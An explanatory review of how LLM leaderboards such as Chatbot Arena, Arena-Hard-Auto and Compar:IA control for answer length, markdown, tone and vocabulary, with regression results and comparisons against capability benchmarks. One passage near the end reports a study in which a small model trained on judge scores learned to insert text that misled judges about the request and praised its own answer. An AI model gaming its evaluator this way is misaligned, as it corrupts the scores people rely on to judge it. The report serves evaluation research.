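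A comparison between a very positive and a neutral answer also involves both coefficients. Every answer has exactly one of the five labels, so the five differences in Z always sum to zero before normalisation. As with the models' strengths, only the contrasts between tones affect the predictions, and a single tone coefficient means little by itself. The contrast here is

0.0285 × 2.36 + 0.0258 × 1.41 ≈ 0.10

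which gives a win rate of 52.6% for two equally strong models whose answers are the same in length, markdown and emoji. Under these assumptions, the units and the second coefficient account for only a small part of the gap.

Length and markdown account for some of the rest. The 64% comes from a simple count of votes, and enthusiastic answers may be longer or more heavily formatted. The same calculation gives 54.1% with coefficients from the regression that omits length and markdown.

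The remaining 10 points or so probably reflect which models write the enthusiastic answers and which prompts call for them. If newer models are both more expressive and better, very positive answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone. The regression assigns that advantage to β, whereas the simple count doesn't separate it from tone. The 64% also comes only from prompts where one model was very enthusiastic and the other neutral. These may be mostly casual or creative requests, where warmth matters more than in questions about code. The 64% would therefore be a poor estimate of what a developer could gain by making a model more cheerful.

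### Tone as part of the request

Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and even beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is likely because some users ask for harsh answers, with prompts such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me". These users would prefer a harsh joke to a polite refusal. Chen and colleagues don't report the win rates without these prompts, which would have tested the explanation.

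If the explanation is right, the harsh tone in these answers is part of the content. The labelling model can't account for this because it is instructed to ignore the user's messages. It labels an insult "very negative" whether the user requested the insult or asked a question about taxes. The regression then estimates one coefficient for both cases, and the reported value of −0.0034 could be an average of a large benefit and a large penalty. Subtracting it would then give the wrong correction in both cases.

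In Chen and colleagues' data, negative answers lose to neutral ones 64% of the time and lose to every other tone as well. This doesn't fit their suggestion that users prefer emotional expression of any kind to a dry answer. Some of the negative answers may be refusals, which can easily sound dismissive. If so, voters would be marking them down for not answering, and a control for tone would partly excuse a model for refusing.

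The same difficulty affects the other coefficients, because voters don't all want the same presentation. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from the site to estimate how preferences vary with the content of the prompt, and found significant differences in taste, mainly over stylistic features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. A single γ for each feature averages over these differences. An evaluator could reduce the problem by estimating separate coefficients for different types of request, or by labeling whether the user asked for a particular tone or format.

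### The missing randomised trials

Both posts acknowledge that the analysis is observational. Chen and colleagues warn that a positive tone may accompany better answers. For example, a chatbot that has solved a user's problem may sound more cheerful than one that hasn't. Controlling for tone would then over-adjust, as controlling for length can.

In 2024, Li and colleagues said they would run randomised trials on the effects of length, markdown and other features. Such a trial could randomly assign voters to see the same answer with or without its markdown.

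Arena doesn't appear to have published such a trial. The copy of the 2024 post on its current website still describes the trials as a future plan. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged all changes to its ranking methods since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry about a randomised test of style up to 26 October 2026, but this doesn't rule one out, because a trial need not change the leaderboard. The log does describe an experiment from March 2026 onwards in which Arena turned 10% of direct chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. This produced more votes but didn't vary how the answers looked.

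### Which controls Arena uses now

Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in its search ranking, where models answer with the help of web results. It announced that it would be "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied the difference. This suggests that the plain model was not already the default elsewhere. A 2026 bug report by the user andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*, also supports this reading, because it complained that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the published data.

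Arena now publishes four of its ten rankings (text, vision, search and document) both with and without style control, so anyone can compare the raw and adjusted strengths. The rankings for web development, images and video have only one version. The log has no entry after August 2025 that makes style control the default for search again.

The features used for style control still seem to be length and markdown. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the company included token and markdown counts for style control when it released 140,000 conversations from the text ranking in July 2025. It didn't include measures of emoji or tone. The style coefficients had been fairly stable over the period studied. Chen and colleagues had promised to add sentiment control to all categories "soon", and that sentence is still on Arena's website. The log records no such change, so sentiment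 control has probably remained an experiment.

Arena added two other terms in May 2026, when it began to count votes from direct chats that had been converted into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Each new term controls for one of these biases in the text, vision, search and document rankings.

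## Arena-Hard-Auto, where a model judges and markdown is controlled

Arena-Hard-Auto applies Chatbot Arena's style control to a model judge's verdicts. Li, Chiang and colleagues designed it to predict how a model would rank on Chatbot Arena, for about $20 per model (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). Tianle Li and Wei-Lin Chiang also wrote the original post on style control. Their 2024 scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the judge, the baseline and every model they ranked, but their experiments are still a useful test of the method.

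### Prompts, baseline and judge

The researchers began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and prompts in languages other than English, then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500, mostly technical problems.

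Every model answers all 500 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own solution, then chooses one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly better, either is slightly better, or they tie. It sees each pair in both orders, so every model receives 1,000 verdicts.

According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Arena-Hard credits a model with three wins when the judge finds its answer significantly better, one win when the answer is only slightly better, and half a win for a tie. This weighting spreads scores further apart. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92.0% on the November 2024 leaderboard but 79% in the data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which spaces the verdicts evenly.

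### Style control with a single opponent

Arena-Hard-Auto uses Chatbot Arena's regression, with a relative difference for each presentation feature. The paper's appendix lists the features as length in tokens and the density (number per token) of headers, bold elements and lists. The first version of Chatbot Arena's regression used counts of these elements, which correlate more strongly with length.

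Every comparison is against the same baseline, GPT-4-0314, so a Bradley–Terry fit without style terms reproduces each model's win rate against it. The regression estimates the style coefficients from differences among each model's own answers, but also uses those coefficients to correct for style differences between models. This assumes that heavy formatting helps a model that always uses it as much as it helps other models on the prompts where they use it.

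The truncation attack on AlpacaEval should be less effective here, because all models share the style coefficients and a single manipulated model contributes only a small part of the data used to fit them.

Li and colleagues don't publish the coefficients for GPT-4 Turbo. In their appendix, they call length the most influential feature, but they describe the coefficients as effects on human preferences, so they may be referring to Chatbot Arena's voters rather than the model judge.

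The adjustment changed the order at the top of the leaderboard. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page preserves the project's documentation from late 2024, with both versions of the ranking. Without style control, o1-mini came first with 92.0%, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third with 85.2%. With style control, Claude led with 86.4% and o1-mini was fourth with 79.3%. The answers from o1-mini averaged 1,399 tokens, about twice as many as Claude's. Terse models gained, as they had on AlpacaEval. Claude 2.0, whose answers averaged 295 tokens, rose from 24.0% to 36.6%.

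### Can an instruction raise the score?

To test whether developers could exploit the judge's stylistic biases, Li and colleagues ran three models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They instructed the models to explain things in as much detail as possible, use as much markdown as possible, be chatty, or never use markdown. The table shows the raw and adjusted scores.

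| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Detailed | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Markdown | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |
| No markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.0 → 6.8 | 18.3 → 14.0 | 8.5 → 5.9 |

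The paper gives no margins of error for this test. On the leaderboards that Ecosyste.ms preserves, the 95% interval for Llama-3.1-70B extends about 3 points in each direction. If the errors of two scores are independent, a difference of less than about 4 points could be noise. The same Llama model has a raw score of 44.5 in the test but 55.7 on the leaderboard. Li and colleagues don't explain this gap, so the test's scores are best compared only with each other.

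Asking for detail raised Llama's raw score by 9.0 points. After the adjustment, the detailed version scored 1.9 points below the unmodified one, a difference within the noise. The same instruction raised the other two models' raw scores by only 1.4 and 2.5 points, and after the adjustment both scored 4.3 points below their unmodified versions. The adjustment removed the whole reward for detail, and perhaps more.

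The unmodified version of every model had the highest adjusted score, so none of the four instructions would have helped a developer. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the adjusted scores through length or markdown. Four one-sentence instructions are too little evidence for that conclusion, since a developer could also train a model to score well under the judge and the regression.

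### The penalty for markdown

The result for Llama's markdown version is harder to defend. Its raw score was only 0.4 points above the unmodified model's, so the judge had hardly rewarded the markdown. After the adjustment, its score was 6.8 points below the unmodified model's, while the other versions of Llama were all within 2.2 points.

The average features of Llama's answers show what the regression corrected for. Markdown elements are per 100 tokens.

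| Instruction | Tokens | Headers | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 0.084 | 0.728 | 1.380 |
| Detailed | 834 | 0.025 | 0.961 | 1.470 |
| Markdown | 601 | 0.257 | 1.776 | 1.695 |
| Chatty | 623 | 0.011 | 0.679 | 1.173 |
| No markdown | 522 | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.986 |

The markdown version's answers were almost the same length on average as the unmodified model's, but had three times the density of headers and more than twice the density of bold text. Nearly all of its extra correction must therefore come from the markdown terms. In log odds, the adjustment lowered the unmodified model's score by 0.11 and the markdown version's by 0.42, so the regression counts the additional markdown as an advantage of about 0.30. If this were right and the content had stayed the same, the markdown instruction would have raised Llama's raw score from 44.5% to about 52%, but the score rose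 only to 44.9%.

One explanation is that the regression over-corrects. Models usually add headers and bold text selectively, perhaps to answers that benefit from structure or are better anyway, and the coefficient reflects those cases. A model that must use as much markdown as possible also adds it where it doesn't help, so the regression subtracts a benefit that the model never received. The effect may also level off or reverse as markdown increases, which a single coefficient can't represent.

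The other explanation is that the instruction made the content worse. Attention to formatting may lead a model to explain less or make more mistakes. In that case, the markdown raised the raw score, the weaker content lowered it by about as much, and the adjusted score correctly showed the loss in quality.

The other two models offer some support for the second explanation. Gemini's raw score fell by 4.1 points with the markdown instruction and GPT-3.5's by 1.1, so for them some of the gap was there before any adjustment. If over-correction were the only cause, the adjusted loss should also be larger for models that added more markdown. By the same calculation as for Llama, the regression assigned the extra markdown an advantage of about 0.30 for Llama, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for Gemini. But the adjusted losses were similar, at 0.29, 0.25 and 0.31 respectively. A roughly equal loss of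 quality in all three models would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that penalizes excessive formatting. Three models are too few to settle the question. Li and colleagues could have separated the explanations by adding markdown to finished answers without changing the words.

The size of the correction also suggests that markdown influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than those of Chatbot Arena's voters. With the voters' coefficients from August 2024, an answer would need about four standard deviations more of each of headers, lists and bold text to gain 0.30 in log odds. An evaluator who used those coefficients for this judge would have corrected far too little by the regression's standard.

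### Plain and chatty answers

The instruction to avoid markdown lowered all three raw scores. Llama lost 7.0 points, which the adjustment reduced to 1.8. Gemini lost 16.9 points, or 13.0 after adjustment. Gemini only partly followed the instruction, reducing its density of bold text by about a third, so a change in visible formatting is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The instruction may have affected something the regression doesn't measure. Code blocks are one possibility, since they are also markdown and many of the prompts are technical, but the paper doesn't examine this.

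Chattiness made no difference to Llama's raw score and lowered Gemini's by 10.4 points and GPT-3.5's by 6.0. The regression has no term for tone, so any effect of tone on the judge remains in the adjusted scores. After the adjustment, the chatty version of Gemini scored 14.0 points below the unmodified one, and the chatty version of GPT-3.5 scored 5.9 points below. These results don't show how the judge responds to friendliness alone, because a chatty model may also spend less of its answer on the technical problem.

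### The 98.6% agreement with human votes

Li and colleagues also compared the model judge's ranking of 20 models with a ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts. They applied style control to the human votes. The first two columns use the same model verdicts with and without the adjustment.

| Agreement with style-controlled human ranking | Adjusted | Raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
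|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence agreement | 98.6% | 94.4% | 83.8% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 98.6% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Kendall rank correlation | 93.7% | 85.3% | 70.5% |

Confidence agreement scores each pair of models +1 if both rankings separate the two with confidence and agree on the order, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either ranking can't separate them. The paper describes the result as an average over all pairs, but the reported figure can't be exactly that, because it is higher than 86.8%, the share of pairs that the adjusted benchmark separates.

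The published percentages are consistent with a score over 142 of the 190 possible pairs of models, probably the pairs that the human votes can separate. 94.4% would then be 134 points and 98.6% would be 140. That six-point improvement comes from between three and six pairs, depending on whether the adjustment reversed wrong orders, which gains two points each, or resolved uncertain ones, which gains one.

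This improvement doesn't show that adjusted verdicts are closer to what people prefer, because the 94.4% compares raw model verdicts with adjusted human votes. Those two rankings differ in method as well as in who judged. When Li and colleagues compared raw model verdicts with raw human votes on hard prompts, the confidence agreement was also 98.6%, though the rank correlations, at 96.7% and 87.4%, were somewhat lower than with both sides adjusted. The model and human rankings therefore matched about equally well whether both were adjusted or neither was, and agreement fell when only the human votes were adjusted.

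High agreement between two adjusted rankings is evidence that the rankings are consistent, but not that the adjusted scores are valid measures of quality apart from presentation. If the regression over-adjusts for length in both rankings, both will contain the same error and still agree. An independent measure of quality, such as questions with known answers, could reveal the error.

As another check, the paper reports the Pearson correlation between a model's score and the average length of its answers, which style control reduced from 0.36 to 0.19. This confirms that the regression weakened the link with length, as intended, but not that bias explained the whole link.

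*Decentralized Arena* (2025), another benchmark with model judges, also controls for length, headers, lists and bold text. Its appendix reports better agreement with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled rankings with all four features in the regression than with only one. The human rankings used as the reference have the same limitation here.

When critics cited a gain on Arena-Hard as evidence about Chatbot Arena, the maintainers at Arena replied that Arena-Hard, a static set of 500 prompts with a model judge and no human labels, was "not representative of Chatbot Arena".

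### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 appeared around April 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection on Hugging Face is marked as updated on 24 April. The new version has 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts, with o3-mini as the baseline, and 250 creative-writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline.

According to Yorke, the official setup in the documentation applies style control and has Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with GPT-4.1 as a second option. In the code Yorke used, GPT-4.1 is the default. Two scores labelled "Arena-Hard 2.0" can therefore come from different judges. Based on Yorke's description of the current software, the controlled features still appear to be length and markdown.

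The default instructions also tell the judge to prefer concise answers, defined as clear and not excessive. The evaluator thus deals with length twice, first by asking the judge to penalise padding and then by comparing the models at equal length. The instructions don't mention markdown, so only the regression adjusts for it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, publish creative-writing scores with and without style control, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Some of the corrections are very large:

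| Model | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 35.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8 | 47.2 |

The adjustment triples Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of beating the baseline and divides OpenThinker2's by about 12. On Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length changed the odds by only 28%. Either presentation affects GPT-4.1's verdicts much more strongly in creative writing, or length and markdown are correlated with other qualities that improve its verdicts. If a model's answers differ greatly from the baseline's on every prompt, its adjusted score is also an extrapolation, as it can be on AlpacaEval.

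Style coefficients need to be refitted when the judge changes. Yorke had several judges compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. As judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-4.1 mini a raw score 3.97 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. When style coefficients were fitted separately for each judge, the difference shrank to 1.95 points. Reusing GPT-4.1's coefficients would have subtracted the same amount from both scores and left the difference unchanged. Yorke cautions that the separate fits don't isolate an effect of style, because they absorb each judge's own response to length and formatting.

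Small differences between adjusted scores may also be noise. Yorke ran the default GPT-4.1 judge three times on identical answers at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

Style control also offers little protection against answers that manipulate the judge in other ways. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Llama-3.1-8B on scores that another model gave its answers. It learned to add text that misled judges about the user's request and praised its own answer. Its raw score on creative writing was 99.2%, and style control lowered it only to 90.8%, second to o3. It also came second on the hard prompts, scoring 86.2% after style control to o3's 86.8%.

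## Compar:IA and the test against capability benchmarks

Arena-Hard-Auto checked its adjusted ranking against another adjusted ranking. Benchmarks with known answers offer a more independent check, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues published one for Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena. The judges on Compar:IA are people, mostly French speakers, so, as with Chatbot Arena, applying the method to a model judge requires estimating the coefficients again.

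### The voters and their votes

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. It works much like Chatbot Arena. Visitors don't need an account, and they can continue the conversation before they vote. The site then names the models and estimates how much energy they used. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that about 89% of the prompts are in French. Science, technology and education make up nearly a third of the topics, possibly because many schools and universities use the site.

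The study uses data released in July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues kept only French conversations in which the voter chose a winner, with one vote per conversation. They also excluded three models with fewer than 100 comparisons, which left 137,113 votes on 116 models. The first model won 49.94% of the time, so the order of the answers made no difference.

In 11.2% of the conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so a count of bold text in the complete conversation would include text the user hadn't seen when they voted. The researchers therefore joined each model's messages up to the vote, removed any hidden reasoning, and measured the presentation features on what was left.

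### Formatting features alone and together

The researchers first added each formatting feature to a Bradley–Terry model separately, then added all five at once. The table shows how much the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

| Feature | Alone | Together | 95% interval (together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +16.0% to +22.4% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +3.0% to +12.6% |
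| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +4.5% to +9.0% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +1.5% to +5.4% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | −0.8% to +4.5% |

Every estimate shrinks in the joint regression because the features tend to occur together, as length and lists did on Chatbot Arena. The header coefficient, for instance, depends on comparisons in which one answer has more headers but not more bold text.

Because the features overlap, an evaluator who estimated them one at a time and subtracted all the effects would remove about twice as much as the joint regression does. If an answer is one standard deviation ahead of its rival on all five features, the joint coefficients add up to 0.37 in log odds, or 44% higher odds of winning. The five separate coefficients add up to 0.73, or more than double the odds.

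Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether bold text matters more in an answer with headers. None of the ten pairs had a statistically significant interaction after correction for multiple tests.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from Chatbot Arena. The French study standardises the plain difference in counts, while Li and colleagues standardise a relative difference, so one standard deviation doesn't mean the same thing on the two sites.

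### Adding length and language

The next regression has thirteen features. The eight new ones are length, three readability scores, two measures of vocabulary variety, average sentence length and the share of long sentences. Excluding votes where an answer lacks one of these measures leaves 127,092 votes.

On these votes, one standard deviation more bold text goes with 20.4% higher odds when the regression includes only formatting, and 11.0% when it includes everything. In the full regression, the increase drops to 6.8% for headers, 3.3% for emoji, and 1.7% for lists, and the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero. Greater length goes with 8.3% higher odds. Part of the apparent effect of formatting may therefore be an effect of length, or of the completeness that often comes with it.

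Vocabulary variety is more strongly associated with winning than bold text is. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so its coefficient (26.3% lower odds of winning) is hard to separate from that of length. The more useful measure averages the same ratio over a moving window of 50 words. It is almost unrelated to length, and an increase of one standard deviation is associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning.

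It is less clear what the measure of vocabulary variety captures. The association remained when the researchers used another formula for variety (12.7%), removed common function words (11.7%) or left out capitalised words such as names (13.3%). They caution that specialist terms can also raise the score, so they don't call it richness of vocabulary. Repetitive answers will score low, and voters have good reason to dislike repetition. Controlling for vocabulary variety could therefore remove a difference in content, even though calculating the measure doesn't require understanding the text.

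The association with length also varies: one standard deviation more length goes with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A single length coefficient would correct too little for shorter answers and too much for longer ones.

Much of the raw link between style and preference comes from differences between models, because the models people prefer also tend to use more bold text and more varied wording. If the regression leaves out the models' strengths, bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of being preferred and vocabulary variety with 32.3%. Adding a strength term for each model lowers these estimates to 11.0% and 16.8%.

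### Conversations, topics and tasks

About one vote in nine came after the user had sent at least two messages. The researchers estimated separate formatting coefficients for these multi-turn conversations:

| Feature | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

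The drop for bold text is about as steep with all thirteen features in the regression, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The figure for vocabulary variety falls only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest an explanation from educational psychology, where "signalling" means using cues such as headings and emphasis to show a text's structure. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, in which such cues helped people retain and apply what they had learned. They hypothesise that cues matter most on Compar:IA after a single answer, when the voter knows little else about the models. In a longer conversation, the voter also sees how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The researchers note that the meta-analysis tested a related idea, that cues matter less to learners with more prior knowledge, and found no such difference.

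Another possible explanation is that users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in topic, purpose or the quality of the first answers. The study's use of total formatting counts for each conversation may also contribute. Ten extra bold phrases are less conspicuous spread over three answers than in a single one, but the regression treats both as the same difference. Vocabulary variety is a ratio, so a longer conversation doesn't dilute it in this way. The use of totals can't be the full explanation, though, because lists and length are also totals and their coefficients fell much less than that of bold text.

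Bold text had a positive coefficient in all fourteen topics, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. Task type mattered more than topic, especially for code blocks. One standard deviation more code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding requests, but 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. The average over all tasks is close to zero, so an adjustment based on it would barely correct for code blocks in either kind of task. These task results are exploratory, because the researchers sorted the prompts by keywords, didn't validate the sorting, and put about a third of the prompts under "other".

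### How far models moved

Raw ratings and ratings adjusted for formatting alone have a correlation of 0.985, but some models still moved many places in the ranking. The table gives those models' ranks before and after the formatting adjustment, and the number of places they moved when the regression included all thirteen features.

| Model | Raw rank | Formatting controlled | Places moved, all features |
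|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-large-2512 | 3 | 24 | −33 |
| mistral-small-2603 | 9 | 33 | −35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 | −48 |
| gpt-5.3 | 45 | 27 | +43 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 | +28 |

Adjusting for all thirteen features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Models that used heavy formatting, such as the Mistral models, fell, while more concise ones rose, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 34 places.

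As on Chatbot Arena, a small shift in strength can move a model many places. The 19.0% for bold text equals 30 points on the Elo scale. In the June 2026 ranking in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, the tenth-placed model had 1,114 points. If the site uses the same scale, losing 30 points would move that model to 27th place. Its margin of error already extended 18 places down.

Compar:IA's public ranking now controls for length and formatting by default, though visitors can switch the control off. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked on 27 July 2026, the control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but the researchers don't count this as independent evidence. Some surprising results also remained after the adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above the newer and more capable Gemini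 3.1 Pro both before it (5th and 15th) and after it (12th and 27th).

### The comparison with capability benchmarks

If voters' preference for formatting is a bias unrelated to a model's capability, removing it should bring the ranking closer to independent measures of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index and seven individual benchmarks, none of which relies on arena votes.

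Epoch AI, a research group, produces the index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of general capability that combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score of model m on benchmark b = logistic(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the index accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that took different sets of tests.

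The researchers matched models between Compar:IA and each benchmark only when the versions were identical, and they required at least ten matches per benchmark. This excluded SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with nine. For each remaining benchmark, they calculated rank correlations with three rankings based on the same 127,092 votes: the raw ranking, one that controls for formatting, and one that controls for all thirteen features.

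| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
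| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation in every row. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers redrew the matched models 10,000 times and recalculated the differences from the raw correlation:

| Benchmark | Change with formatting controlled (95% interval) | Change with all features controlled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | −0.081 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
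| GPQA Diamond | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | −0.088 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
| LiveBench | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | −0.061 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
| FrontierMath | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | −0.165 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
| SciCode | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | −0.077 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | −0.235 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
| Aider Polyglot | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | +0.158 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

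Every interval includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath with formatting controlled ends exactly at zero. All seven rows show declines, but they aren't independent evidence of a pattern, because many of the same models appear in several rows and the index is itself a composite of benchmarks.

A rough calculation shows how large a change to expect. Suppose the formatting adjustment removes only bias. Once we know a model's adjusted rating, its raw rating then tells us nothing more about its capability, and the correlations multiply:

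r(raw, index) = r(raw, adjusted) × r(adjusted, index)

On these votes, the raw and formatting-controlled ratings correlate at 0.967. If the adjustment removes bias perfectly, the adjusted ranking should correlate with the index at 0.717 / 0.967 = 0.741, a gain of 0.024. If it instead moves models for reasons unrelated to capability, the correlation should fall to 0.717 × 0.967 = 0.693, a loss of 0.024. The interval of −0.079 to +0.054 includes both changes, so 38 models are too few to tell the two cases apart. The result rules out a large improvement, but no large improvement was expected even from perfect removal of bias.

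The adjustment for all thirteen features is more informative because it changes the ratings more. Raw and adjusted ratings correlate at 0.931, so if the adjustment removed only bias, it should have raised the correlation with the index by about 0.05. The upper end of the interval for the change is only +0.005. The full adjustment therefore probably removes something related to capability or adds noise, and adjusting for vocabulary variety is an obvious possible cause. This calculation is suggestive at best, because it assumes that correlations among all 116 models hold for the 38 matched ones and treats rank correlations like ordinary ones.

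The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest among the examples from the public ranking but are not among the 38 models matched with the index. The adjustment may still correct the most extreme cases and do little elsewhere.

### How well a vote can track capability

The raw correlation of 0.717 between the public's votes and the index is about as high as one could expect, since Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Compar:IA's ranking includes models from 2023 to 2026. If much of the correlation comes from telling old models from new ones, an adjustment for formatting will hardly affect it. A comparison among models released within a few months of each other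 would be more sensitive to the adjustment.

An experiment from October 2026, reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to that. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant within the same six days, and people voted blind on the results at a conference and online. The researchers also used twelve benchmarks to measure how far each model had moved from the base model's score towards that of a version trained by NVIDIA. The rank correlation between this progress and the human ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. It barely changed because the adjustment left the models in much the same order, even though it cut the gap between the best and worst from 365 points to 208. Huang and colleagues note that, with ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. By that standard, even the raw correlations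 with ARC-AGI-2 and Aider Polyglot in the French study could be due to chance.

The same experiment suggests that the strong association with bold text in the French data may not be typical. In the experiment's first round of voting, one standard deviation more bold text went with 25% higher odds of winning, but in a second round, with retrained models, it made no difference. Each round had only about a thousand votes or fewer, so the margins of error are wide.

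Huang and colleagues also compared each benchmark with the human ratings. Agreement was highest for WildBench (0.95), where a model judge scores chat answers. It was 0.85 for Arena-Hard and 0.10 for a mathematics competition with known answers. Model judges may favor the same presentation as the voters. If so, removing the effect of presentation from the votes would lower the agreement even if the adjustment worked perfectly, so an evaluator testing an adjusted ranking should avoid model-judged benchmarks.

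Zilinskas and colleagues made a similar comparison with LMArena's rankings. Controlling for formatting raised the correlation with all four versions of the rankings they tried, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 for the raw overall ranking and from 0.701 to 0.773 for the style-controlled French one. Again, the intervals for these changes all included zero. Controlling for all thirteen features lowered all four correlations. The correlation with the raw overall ranking fell by 0.082, the only change in either comparison whose interval excluded zero.

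### Bias or a signal of quality

Zilinskas and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results, and both could be true at once. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. Stronger models may also structure their answers more clearly as part of answering better, in which case the adjustment removes a real signal of quality.

Three further checks were inconclusive. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headers correlates with its raw rating at 0.60, and still at 0.46 with its adjusted rating. Better models may format more, but the ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation could also reflect a preference for formatting that the regression failed to remove. The coefficient for bold text is larger among low-rated models (20.3%) than among high-rated ones (13.5%), which could mean that formatting compensates for weak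 content or that weak models gain more from being readable. Finally, the change in a model's rating correlates with its average formatting at −0.98, which confirms only that the regression worked as designed.

The benchmarks can't settle it either, because they mostly measure whether a model reaches the right answer. Someone who asks for advice on a contract also benefits when the important clause is easy to find. If bold text helps with that, it improves the answer without raising the model's score on GPQA Diamond. Controlling for bold text would then remove a real difference in quality from the win rates and leave their correlation with capability roughly unchanged.

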